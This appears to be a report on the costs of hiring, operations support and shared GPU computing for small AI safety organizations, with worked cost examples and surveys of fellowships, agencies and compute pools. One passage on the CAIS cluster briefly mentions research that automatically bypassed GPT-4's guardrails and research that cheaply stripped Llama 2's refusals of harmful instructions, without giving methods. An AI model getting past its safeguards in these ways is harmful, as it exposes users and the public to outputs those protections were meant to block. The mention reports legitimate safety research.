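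Reading all 424 applications took about 35 hours, at five minutes each. Assessing the 27 people who reached a working session with the director, nine of whom went on to a final interview, took longer, about 52 hours.

Other estimates are higher. Good Structures' *Recruitment is extremely important and impactful*, by a recruiter who has helped run several dozen rounds, estimates that a manager spends 50 to 60 hours on hiring one direct report and that colleagues spend about as much again. *Takeaways from EAF's hiring round* describes an older round in which the Effective Altruism Foundation spent about 400 hours on only 66 applicants, made two offers and extended a third person's trial. The process included two interviews and a trial week, so the number of applicants is a poor guide to the hours a round takes.

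Paid tests add to the cost of hiring. Arcadia Impact, a London nonprofit that was hiring seven researchers at once for a new alignment team, paid 50 applicants about $200 each to write a research proposal in four hours (Draganov and Robertson, 2026, *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team*). That came to $10,000, or about $1,400 per position. Draganov thought the test and the references were the best evidence of research ability, and that the interviews mainly helped him judge fit.

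Suppose the five-person group with $900,000 a year wants one more researcher and gets 300 applications. That number is plausible, since Ball (2025) reports in *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?* that most of the roughly 25 roles she had applied for attracted 300 to 400 people. However, someone at 80,000 Hours replied that five rounds there had drawn only about 110 each. The table takes reading speed and interview length from Mieux Donner and the test fee from Arcadia, and the other figures are assumptions.

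| Step | Staff hours | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| Define the role, write the advertisement and test | 10 | – |
| Advertise and invite people to apply | 20 | – |
| Read 300 applications, five minutes each | 25 | – |
| Grade 20 paid tests, 30 minutes each | 10 | $4,000 |
| Interview six people for 70 minutes, two interviewers | 14 | – |
| Call two referees for each of three finalists | 3 | – |
| Total | 82 | $4,000 |

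At $100 an hour, the hire costs $12,200, which is only 1.4% of the group's budget. But 82 hours is two full weeks of somebody's work, and in a team of five that person is probably a researcher.

Ball asked whether such long searches are worth it. One reply cited a survey of leaders in effective altruism, who put the median difference in value between their first and second choices at $50,000 for junior staff and $225,000 for senior staff. If the junior figure is right, another 50 hours of testing, which costs $5,000, breaks even when it leads to hiring the best candidate instead of the second-best in one search out of ten. But Ball noted that the survey had only seven respondents, and another commenter doubted that an organization that ran the same round twice would pick the same person. If the real difference is $10,000, the extra testing has to lead to a better hire half the time to break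 even.

### The same people, tested again and again

Applicants spend far more time on hiring than employers do. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), by an applicant called yeedrag, lists the hours yeedrag spent applying to seven research programmes. MATS took 22 hours and Astra, Constellation's fellowship, took 17.5. All seven took about 63 hours and led to three offers, two of which yeedrag accepted.

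The Pivotal fellowship estimates in *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship?* that an application takes two to four hours. If each takes three hours and 3.5% of applicants are accepted, applicants together spend about 86 hours for each place offered.

Hiring also duplicates work. In late 2025, one applicant found at least five AI-related organizations hiring for similar operations roles. The applications had nearly the same questions but different word limits. If each role draws 300 applications that take half an hour each, applicants spend 750 hours in total. Reading them at about five minutes each takes the five employers another 125 hours. Some of the 1,500 applications come from the same people, so several employers assess the same person's account of the same project.

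Many application forms ask for permission to share the answers with other employers. One applicant always ticked the box, but it never led another employer to contact them.

Asking for references early can also deter applicants. One reader of the Effective Altruism Foundation's account had avoided roles that did this because they didn't want to keep asking their referees for favors. Astra accepts the references and programming test score that a candidate has already given MATS, which spares the referees a second request and saves the candidate two hours of testing.

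### Fellowships as a common filter

Research fellowships already do a lot of screening for employers. They choose from thousands of applicants, and their mentors then watch the fellows work for months. An employer considering a former fellow can ask the mentor how the person handled a failed experiment, which the employer couldn't learn from an application form.

Competition for fellowship places has become severe. According to MATS (2025), its acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, when it accepted about 7% of the applicants who completed every stage. For summer 2026, about 2,200 people applied and MATS made about 120 offers. By one estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, about twice as many as the whole field employed in 2025. Many will go to AI companies, universities or further training, but the small organizations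 clearly can't hire them all.

An internal MATS analysis (2026) of five cohorts found that scores on a standard programming test predicted who was admitted but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings. In three cohorts, everything in the applications together explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in those ratings. The analysis can't show how rejected applicants would have done, and a test will look less useful when nearly everyone admitted has a high score. Even so, employers should give much more weight to what a fellow did in the programme than to their admission. Some of the people MATS rejected would probably have done just as well as those it admitted, which fits Hobbhahn's claim that the field wastes rejected talent.

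AI tools are making early screening harder. About one in six of Mieux Donner's applications showed signs of unedited AI writing. The charity therefore ran each question through leading models and set its scoring so that a typical ChatGPT answer earned about five out of ten. It expects to find fewer and fewer half-hour tasks that a talented person can do and AI can't. If the charity is right, employers will have to rely more on references and on watching people work, and a fellowship can provide both.

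Fellowships help less when a team needs an operations manager, because most select for research. Generalist openings often attract hundreds of applicants, but hardly any have both the experience and the knowledge of the field that employers want. Hobbhahn found plenty of good operations people in 2023, so either the field's needs have changed or Apollo was lucky.

### Directories and recruiters

A talent directory lists people who are open to offers, so that employers can invite suitable candidates instead of waiting for them. *List of databases/job boards to source promising job candidates from* names at least ten, including those of High Impact Professionals, the career adviser Successif, BlueDot and the incubator Catalyze. These shared hiring tools are themselves duplicated, so a hiring manager who wants to search them all has to approach each one.

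Mieux Donner tracked where its candidates came from. The 51 candidates from High Impact Professionals' directory produced no finalists, while 60 from a specialist French job board produced two. This is weak evidence about directories, because at the average success rate 51 applicants would produce only half a finalist. The charity also needed French speakers, and many of its emails to people in the directory went to spam.

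Recruiters can take on more of the work by writing the advertisement, searching for candidates, reading the applications and arranging the interviews. The team still has to define the job, judge technical work and choose the person. In the worked example, a recruiter could take over most of the first 55 hours, so the service is worth about $5,500 at $100 an hour. An agency that charged 20% of a $150,000 salary would cost $30,000, which makes sense only if it finds someone the team would have missed.

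A small organization that makes one or two hires a year can hardly employ its own recruiter. Even larger organizations struggle to find one. In Good Structures' experience, only searches for leaders and for recruiters have consistently failed to find strong candidates. A good recruiter has to manage a large project, understand the field and analyze data, and people who can do all that often move into management or research.

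Sharing a recruiter could also improve hiring. Good Structures rarely sees employers check whether their tests predicted performance, or what became of the people they rejected. A recruiter who places fifty people a year across many teams might learn much more from such checks than a team that hires twice a year.

Constellation does some of this for AI safety employers. Its *Talent Fellows / Contractors* advertises for people to review more than 10,000 applications, using technical interviews, code reviews and reference calls, and to match the best candidates to safety organizations.

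### Kairos and its $50 million

Kairos, a nonprofit founded in 2024 that trains people for AI safety careers, has the money to try this on a larger scale. It runs SPAR, a part-time research programme, and supports university groups. In September 2026 it announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years (Kairos, 2026). SPAR received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Kairos expected to accept well over 500 people, and said many of the additional applications were weak.

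Talent Commons, a shared database of programme participants and job applicants, is the part of Kairos's plan most relevant to small employers. People agree to be listed, can see everything on their profiles and add to it, and can leave at any time. Several organizations that train people for the field are testing it in the United States. Kairos hopes that employers will search there first, and that the database will later support a single application for several research programmes.

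This could finally make the permission box on application forms useful, but it would also give one organization's opinion of a candidate much more influence. A lukewarm note from a rushed reviewer might reach twenty employers, so candidates' right to see their profiles matters a lot. Another sensible rule would be to delete assessments after a year or two, since junior researchers improve quickly.

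Saving employers' time can't justify a grant of this size. If the roughly 75 independent organizations each hired two people a year, at $12,200 per hire, their hiring would cost $1.8 million a year, while Kairos has $25 million a year. Most of its plans are for training, workshops, new projects and an incubator. The grant therefore has to be justified mainly by bringing in people who would otherwise do something else. Kairos counted about 80 people who had taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations after its programmes, and believes it caused a large share of these moves. Kairos verified each person's job, but the share it caused is hard to check.

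Kairos also has to build all this while growing fast. It had three staff in January 2026 and 12 by the announcement, and it planned to reach 18 by the end of the year. One reader warned that it was starting too many things at once. If Talent Commons becomes the normal way to find staff and then loses its funding or its manager, this will affect dozens of employers.

### Why there is no common application

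Since at least 2022, people have proposed a common application for AI safety and effective altruism jobs, like the single form American students can use to apply to many universities. A recruiter recently explored the idea with a funder and surveyed several dozen organizations. About 20 said they would use such a system, at least for operations roles, but would still advertise and run their own hiring process alongside it.

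The employers estimated that a shared application with early vetting would save them a total of 500 to 1,350 hours a year. The recruiter thought running it would take more time than that, which is easy to believe, since one full-time employee works about 1,800 hours a year. A general form also attracts more applicants, many of whom suit none of the jobs, and someone has to screen them all.

This calculation leaves out the applicants' time. In the example of the five operations roles, applicants spent six times as long on the forms as the employers did. An employer has little reason to pay for applicants' convenience, but a funder might, especially if some of them already do safety work and apply for jobs in the evenings. A shared form might save applicants less time than it seems to, because they would apply for more jobs.

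Employers also want different things. Even within MATS, research groups studying the inner workings of models valued mathematics highly, while groups working on controlling AI systems cared more about software engineering and soft skills. A single score would not suit either kind of group very well.

Separate tests also protect candidates from one employer's mistake. Suppose each of five employers has a 40% chance of wrongly rejecting a good applicant. All five would reject that person about 1% of the time if they judged independently, but 40% of the time if they shared one screen. The true gap is smaller because real employers tend to make similar mistakes, but several surveyed organizations worried about a single point of failure.

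Competition also makes sharing harder. A team that has spent 82 hours finding an excellent researcher won't tell its rivals before she signs, but it has no such reason to hide the runner-up. The recruiter already gets three to five requests a month for strong candidates and refers finalists who have agreed to it. With a candidate's consent, High Impact Professionals lists the organizations where they reached the final stage. Sharing finalists, test results and references looks more promising than a common form, because employers can reuse the time-consuming work and still make their own decisions.

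### Operations agencies

A team that has its own charity can buy operations help without joining a host. Impact Ops, an agency founded in April 2023, sells this help to nonprofits. Its three founders had worked on the operations team at Effective Ventures, but Impact Ops is a separate business. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, was an early client.

After two years, Impact Ops had 11 staff and more than 50 active clients, according to its *Lessons learned from two years supporting high-impact nonprofits*. The agency had worked on over 80 hiring rounds and helped more than 15 projects set up legal entities or the systems around them, including Giving What We Can when it left Effective Ventures. It also does bookkeeping, checks donors' backgrounds, builds databases and audits clients' operations.

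Impact Ops built a dashboard for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy group, that shows the balance of each fund and how long the money will last. The client hands over the bookkeeping and the reports, but its board still approves the budget and answers to the regulator. If Impact Ops closed, its clients would have to find another bookkeeper but would still have their money in their own accounts, whereas a sponsored project might lose access to its money if its sponsor failed.

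Impact Ops quotes for each job, so it has no standard price to compare with a host's fee. It earned a little over $1 million in its first two years, or about $20,000 per client, though many clients joined partway through. Its staff worked a combined ten years in that time, so it earned about $100,000 per year of staff work, or almost $60 an hour. The hourly rate for client work must be higher, because staff also spend time on training and finding new business.

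Apart from a start-up loan, client fees funded all of this. Those fees are better evidence than a testimonial because clients could have left or done the work themselves, though most presumably still pay from grants. About half the clients had been operating for three years or less, but the oldest was 38 years old, so demand doesn't end once an organization is established.

Impact Ops doesn't offer fiscal sponsorship. Josh Axford of Impact Ops explains that Anti Entropy offers it through SparkWell, and that Impact Ops provides operational support to both. A SparkWell project's 7% fee therefore covers some of Impact Ops' work as well as charitable status. A team that already has charitable status can go to Impact Ops directly.

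### Freelancers and employers of record

A freelance generalist can book travel, organize events, chase receipts and answer routine email in a few hours a week. In late 2025 Kairos advertised part-time contract work on SPAR at $25 to $45 an hour. At those rates, ten hours a week for 48 weeks costs $12,000 to $21,600. Kairos's 2026 salaries for full-time generalists were $105,000 to $145,000, and up to $200,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area.

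The founder still has to assign the work and check it. A freelancer who leaves may be the only person who knows how the team pays its invoices, so the team needs written instructions and its own logins from the start. Good generalists may be hard to find while so many organizations want them. Kairos and Constellation have started a residency to train more.

The five-person group would pay a host $63,000 a year at 7%. Hiring an agency and a freelancer for $20,000 a year each would cost $23,000 less. The group would still have to buy its own insurance and legal advice, and the founder would have to manage two suppliers, so the real saving might be small.

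An employer of record solves a narrower problem, that of a researcher who has a grant but no employer. If a researcher in Stockholm wins a grant from an American foundation, for example, EA Sweden, the national effective altruism group, can receive the grant, employ the researcher and handle the payroll and taxes, while the researcher decides what to work on. EA Sweden supported six people in one year through this service and fiscal sponsorship.

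Commercial employers of record usually charge a flat monthly fee for each person. At $600 a month (an illustrative figure), one employee costs $7,200 a year on top of salary and payroll taxes. If a foreign entity with its own payroll would cost $20,000 a year, the employer of record is cheaper for one or two people and more expensive for three.

The team manages the employee from day to day, but it can't dismiss them or change their contract without going through the employer of record. The contracts also have to transfer ownership of the research from the employee to the employer of record and then to the team. The team should check this before the employee writes any code, and should ask who would sponsor a visa if the employee needed one.

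## Shared computing power

Every team needs payroll, but only some need much computing power. A policy group can manage with laptops and a few chatbot subscriptions, while a group that trains models may spend more on computing than on rent, accountants and recruitment combined.

A technical group rents graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once, to train models or to study the inner workings of open-weight models, which anyone can download. It also pays companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, usually by the amount of text sent and received, to use models that can't be downloaded.

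Granted, a site that lists research funding, puts the computing budget of Anthropic's safety fellowship at roughly $60,000 per fellow for four months. The H100, an older Nvidia chip, rented for $2.95 an hour in late November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that price, $60,000 would rent seven H100s continuously for the four months. Three researchers who used that much all year would cost $540,000, or 60% of the five-person group's $900,000 budget. Anthropic can afford to be generous, so most small groups probably spend much less.

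Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips cost more, at $9.52 an hour for the B200 and $10.85 for the B300. They are also faster, so they can still be the cheaper choice for a large job.

### What the groups duplicate

Computing, including access to commercial models, is mostly a variable cost, so four groups that share an account save little beyond a possible volume discount.

The engineering and security work is closer to a fixed cost, because it takes nearly as long for eight processors as for 32.

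Minimum commitments are the other fixed cost, and they vary with the market. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that providers gained enough bargaining power in early 2026 to demand longer contracts and more money up front, and that some of the largest no longer rented out single servers, which usually hold eight GPUs. The investor Tunguz reported that CoreWeave, a large provider, had raised its minimum contract from one year to three. A team with a one-year grant can't responsibly sign a three-year contract, but a pool with several funders might be able to.

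### Four groups and one pool

A processor that costs *p* an hour and is busy for a fraction *u* of the time costs *p/u* per useful hour. Suppose four groups each reserve eight H100s for a year and use them 40% of the time. They could do the same work with 16 shared processors at 80% use, or with 24 at 53%.

| | Four separate reservations | Pool of 16 | Pool of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor-hours paid for | 280,320 | 140,160 | 210,240 |
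| Processor-hours used | 112,128 | 112,128 | 112,128 |
| Yearly rent | $826,944 | $413,472 | $620,208 |
| Rent per useful hour | $7.38 | $3.69 | $5.53 |
| With a $180,000 administrator | – | $5.29 | $7.14 |
| Average wait for a job to start | 6.7 hours | 17.8 hours | 2.0 hours |

The waits are calculated for jobs that each use eight processors and last ten hours on average, with random arrivals and exponentially distributed lengths. For one block of eight processors, queueing theory gives an average wait of *u/(1 − u)* times the average job length. For two shared blocks, the average wait is *u²/(1 − u²)* times that length.

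The pool of 16 saves $233,472 a year after paying the administrator, or about $58,000 per group. If each group had been spending three hours a week on its own machines, the pool would also free staff time worth $62,400 a year at $100 an hour.

But the average job starts 11 hours later. The groups run about 1,400 jobs a year, so the $233,472 saving comes to $167 per job. If the delays fall evenly across the week, 2.6 of the 11 hours are working hours. A researcher who can do nothing else in that time loses about $265 worth of work. Leaving aside the time saved on maintenance, the pool of 16 is worthwhile only if researchers can make good use of a little over a third of those working hours.

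The pool of 24 saves only about $27,000 after the administrator's salary, but its jobs start sooner than they did when the groups worked alone. A funder that judges a pool by how busy it is would push it towards a longer queue.

All this depends on the groups needing their processors at different times. Machine-learning researchers often work towards the same conference deadlines. If all four groups want eight processors in the week before a deadline, the pool of 16 can give them only four each, half of what each would have had alone.

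The groups may also not need their own pool, because they could rent from a cloud provider that already runs one. In mid-October, the median advertised price of an H100 without a long contract was $3.53 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At that price, the 112,128 useful hours would cost about $396,000, less than the rent for the pool of 16, and nobody would have to manage a queue. Real bills would be somewhat higher, since people forget to switch machines off.

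Renting processors by the hour fails in a shortage. SemiAnalysis found in early 2026 that capacity without a contract had sold out for every type of GPU, and that some renters were subletting parts of their clusters. By late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. A reserved pool would therefore mainly protect against another shortage, and groups that can get processors by the hour have little reason to build one now.

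### The pools that exist

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) runs the best-known computing pool built for AI safety research. It has a support team and 256 A100s, the generation of Nvidia chip before the H100, and it is free to use. In April 2025 its application form was closed. By September 2025, CAIS was accepting new outside users only if they had an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization, so a new small nonprofit without such a grant can't apply. The experts CAIS lists as users are almost all university professors.

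The cluster has a strong list of publications. Its users found an automatic way past the safety guardrails of GPT-4 and other models, and built a simple lie detector for language models. A paper it supported on the trustworthiness of GPT models won an award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Some of this research would have happened without the cluster. In one project, researchers with a budget of a few hundred dollars nearly eliminated Llama 2's refusals to follow harmful instructions. They could have bought the computing power from any cloud provider.

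The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is much larger and serves all of American science. It gives researchers access to computers, data and models from government, universities and more than 25 private partners. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) leads it and reports over 800 research projects since the pilot began in January 2024. GovCIO Media's *NSF Moves to Establish Permanent National AI Research Hub* includes nonprofits among NAIRR's intended users, so an independent safety group may have a chance of getting access. But it would compete with researchers in medicine, fusion and materials science.

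In September 2026, NSF made NAIRR a long-term programme. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that NSF awarded $35 million over five years for an operations center at the San Diego Supercomputer Center. Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026) describes a monthly allocation cycle, so the wait should be shorter than for most grants. The pilot served about 900 teams and educators in two and a half years. If that rate continues, the center's coordination and support will cost around $19,000 per team or educator, in addition to the cost of the computing itself.

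The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), an NSF-funded project led by Northeastern University, shares loaded models instead of blocks of processors. A researcher sends it a short program that reads or changes a model's internal activity while the model processes text. NDIF runs the program on a copy of the model shared by many users, then sends back the results.

Sharing one copy of a very large model can save a great deal of money. A model with 405 billion parameters takes up about 810 gigabytes at the usual precision, more than eight H100s can hold. A group that wanted its own copy might rent two eight-GPU servers for $1,133 a day, and they would sit idle while it studied the results. Most experiments of this kind are brief, so people can take turns without waiting long. NDIF is little use to a group that wants to train a large model from scratch, and it can't provide access to the internals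 of a private commercial model.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) offers computing power alongside grants through its Alignment Project. The project's 2025 grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and AISI can add cloud credits, credits for commercial models and advice from its own researchers. CIFAR, a Canadian research organization that contributed to the fund, valued Amazon's cloud credits at up to £5 million in total. Split equally among the 60 projects funded in the first round, £5 million would be about £83,000 each.

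Applications closed on September 10, 2025. Griffin (2026) reported the awards on March 7 in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*, so applicants waited up to six months. AISI chose the 60 teams from more than 800 applications, about one in 13. It planned a second round for summer 2026. The first projects have had less than a year, so it is too soon to judge their research.

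In October 2026, Nvidia pledged $250 million worth of computing over five years for AI safety research in the United Kingdom, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026). At $2.95 an hour per H100, the average of $50 million a year would keep more than 1,900 H100s running, over seven times as many processors as CAIS has. Nvidia may value the computing at a higher price, in which case the pledge would cover fewer processors.

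### Paying one group directly

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has funded two computing clusters with overlapping users at Berkeley. In March 2022 it recommended $1,443,540 over three years for Hofvarpnir Studios to build and maintain a cluster for Jacob Steinhardt's laboratory. Researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) were to use it too, according to *Hofvarpnir Studios — Compute Cluster for AI Safety Research*, a page published by Good Ventures, the foundation that provides much of Coefficient Giving's money. A separate grant of $1,126,160 paid for CHAI to have an in-house cluster, more computing and a part-time system administrator.

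In May 2025 it recommended another $2,587,634 over three years, this time for Steinhardt's laboratory to buy computing for itself and other Berkeley affiliates, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research*. That is about $863,000 a year, slightly more than the four groups in the example together spend on their separate reservations. A laboratory of that size can keep its own processors busy and pay someone to manage them, so it would gain much less from a pool than a team of five would.

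Epoch AI lists a $600,000 compute budget that Coefficient Giving provided in July 2026, three months before a general grant of $22.7 million. Epoch tests many companies' models, so it presumably spends much of its compute budget on commercial access to them, which a shared cluster can't replace.

Money is usually more useful than credits because the group can look for the best price. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) found H100s for rent at $2.20 to $12.29 an hour. A $50,000 credit would buy about 22,700 hours from the cheapest provider and 4,100 from the most expensive. Credits still help a group that would otherwise get nothing. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's model-training service, to people doing safety research on open-weight models.

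Some funders combine computing with other support. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers grants, office space and computing at hubs in San Francisco and Berlin. Applicants can request just one of the three if that is all they need, but the institute gives priority to people who want to work at a hub in person. The program therefore suits a new team that needs all three better than an established group that needs only computing.

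### When to keep a separate budget

Confidential work is the clearest case of work that doesn't suit a shared pool, because the pool's administrators can often read users' files and a mistake in the settings could show those files to other users. As with a shared office, a group should check whether its confidentiality agreement allows shared machines. NAIRR's focus on open research also makes it a poor fit for work whose results a group can't publish.

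Urgent work needs its own processors or a guaranteed place at the front of the queue. If a company gives outside testers five days before it releases a model, an average wait of 18 hours uses up 15% of that time, and some jobs will wait much longer. If urgent jobs go first, other jobs wait longer, and the groups have to agree on what counts as urgent.

A shared cluster also commits everyone to the same hardware. CAIS's A100s are fine for many experiments on small models, but a group has to rent chips elsewhere if it wants to measure how a model behaves on the newest ones or if its software needs a chip from another manufacturer.

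Buying a cluster adds the risk that rental prices will fall before it has paid for itself. Spheron, which rents out GPUs and so has a reason to make buying look expensive, prices one H100 without a server at $25,000 to $35,000. At $30,000, a card in use 40% of the time would replace about $10,300 of rented hours a year and pay for itself in 2.9 years, or in about 1.5 years at 80% use. Electricity, servers and staff would lengthen both periods.

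If rents fall by 35% a year, the card would never pay for itself at 40% use, because all the rent it could ever replace comes to only $24,000. At 80% use, it would pay for itself in about 2.3 years. A fall of that size is plausible. In late November, SpaceX reportedly cut its rents for small Blackwell clusters by up to 35%, according to 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper report.

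Rents can also rise. The price of a one-year H100 contract went from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour between October 2025 and March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, although in late 2025 most people in the industry expected H100s to get much cheaper as Blackwell chips arrived. A pool that had bought its processors that autumn would have avoided the increase. But a small charity has no special ability to predict chip prices, and if it rents for a few months at a time, the provider takes most of the risk that they will fall.
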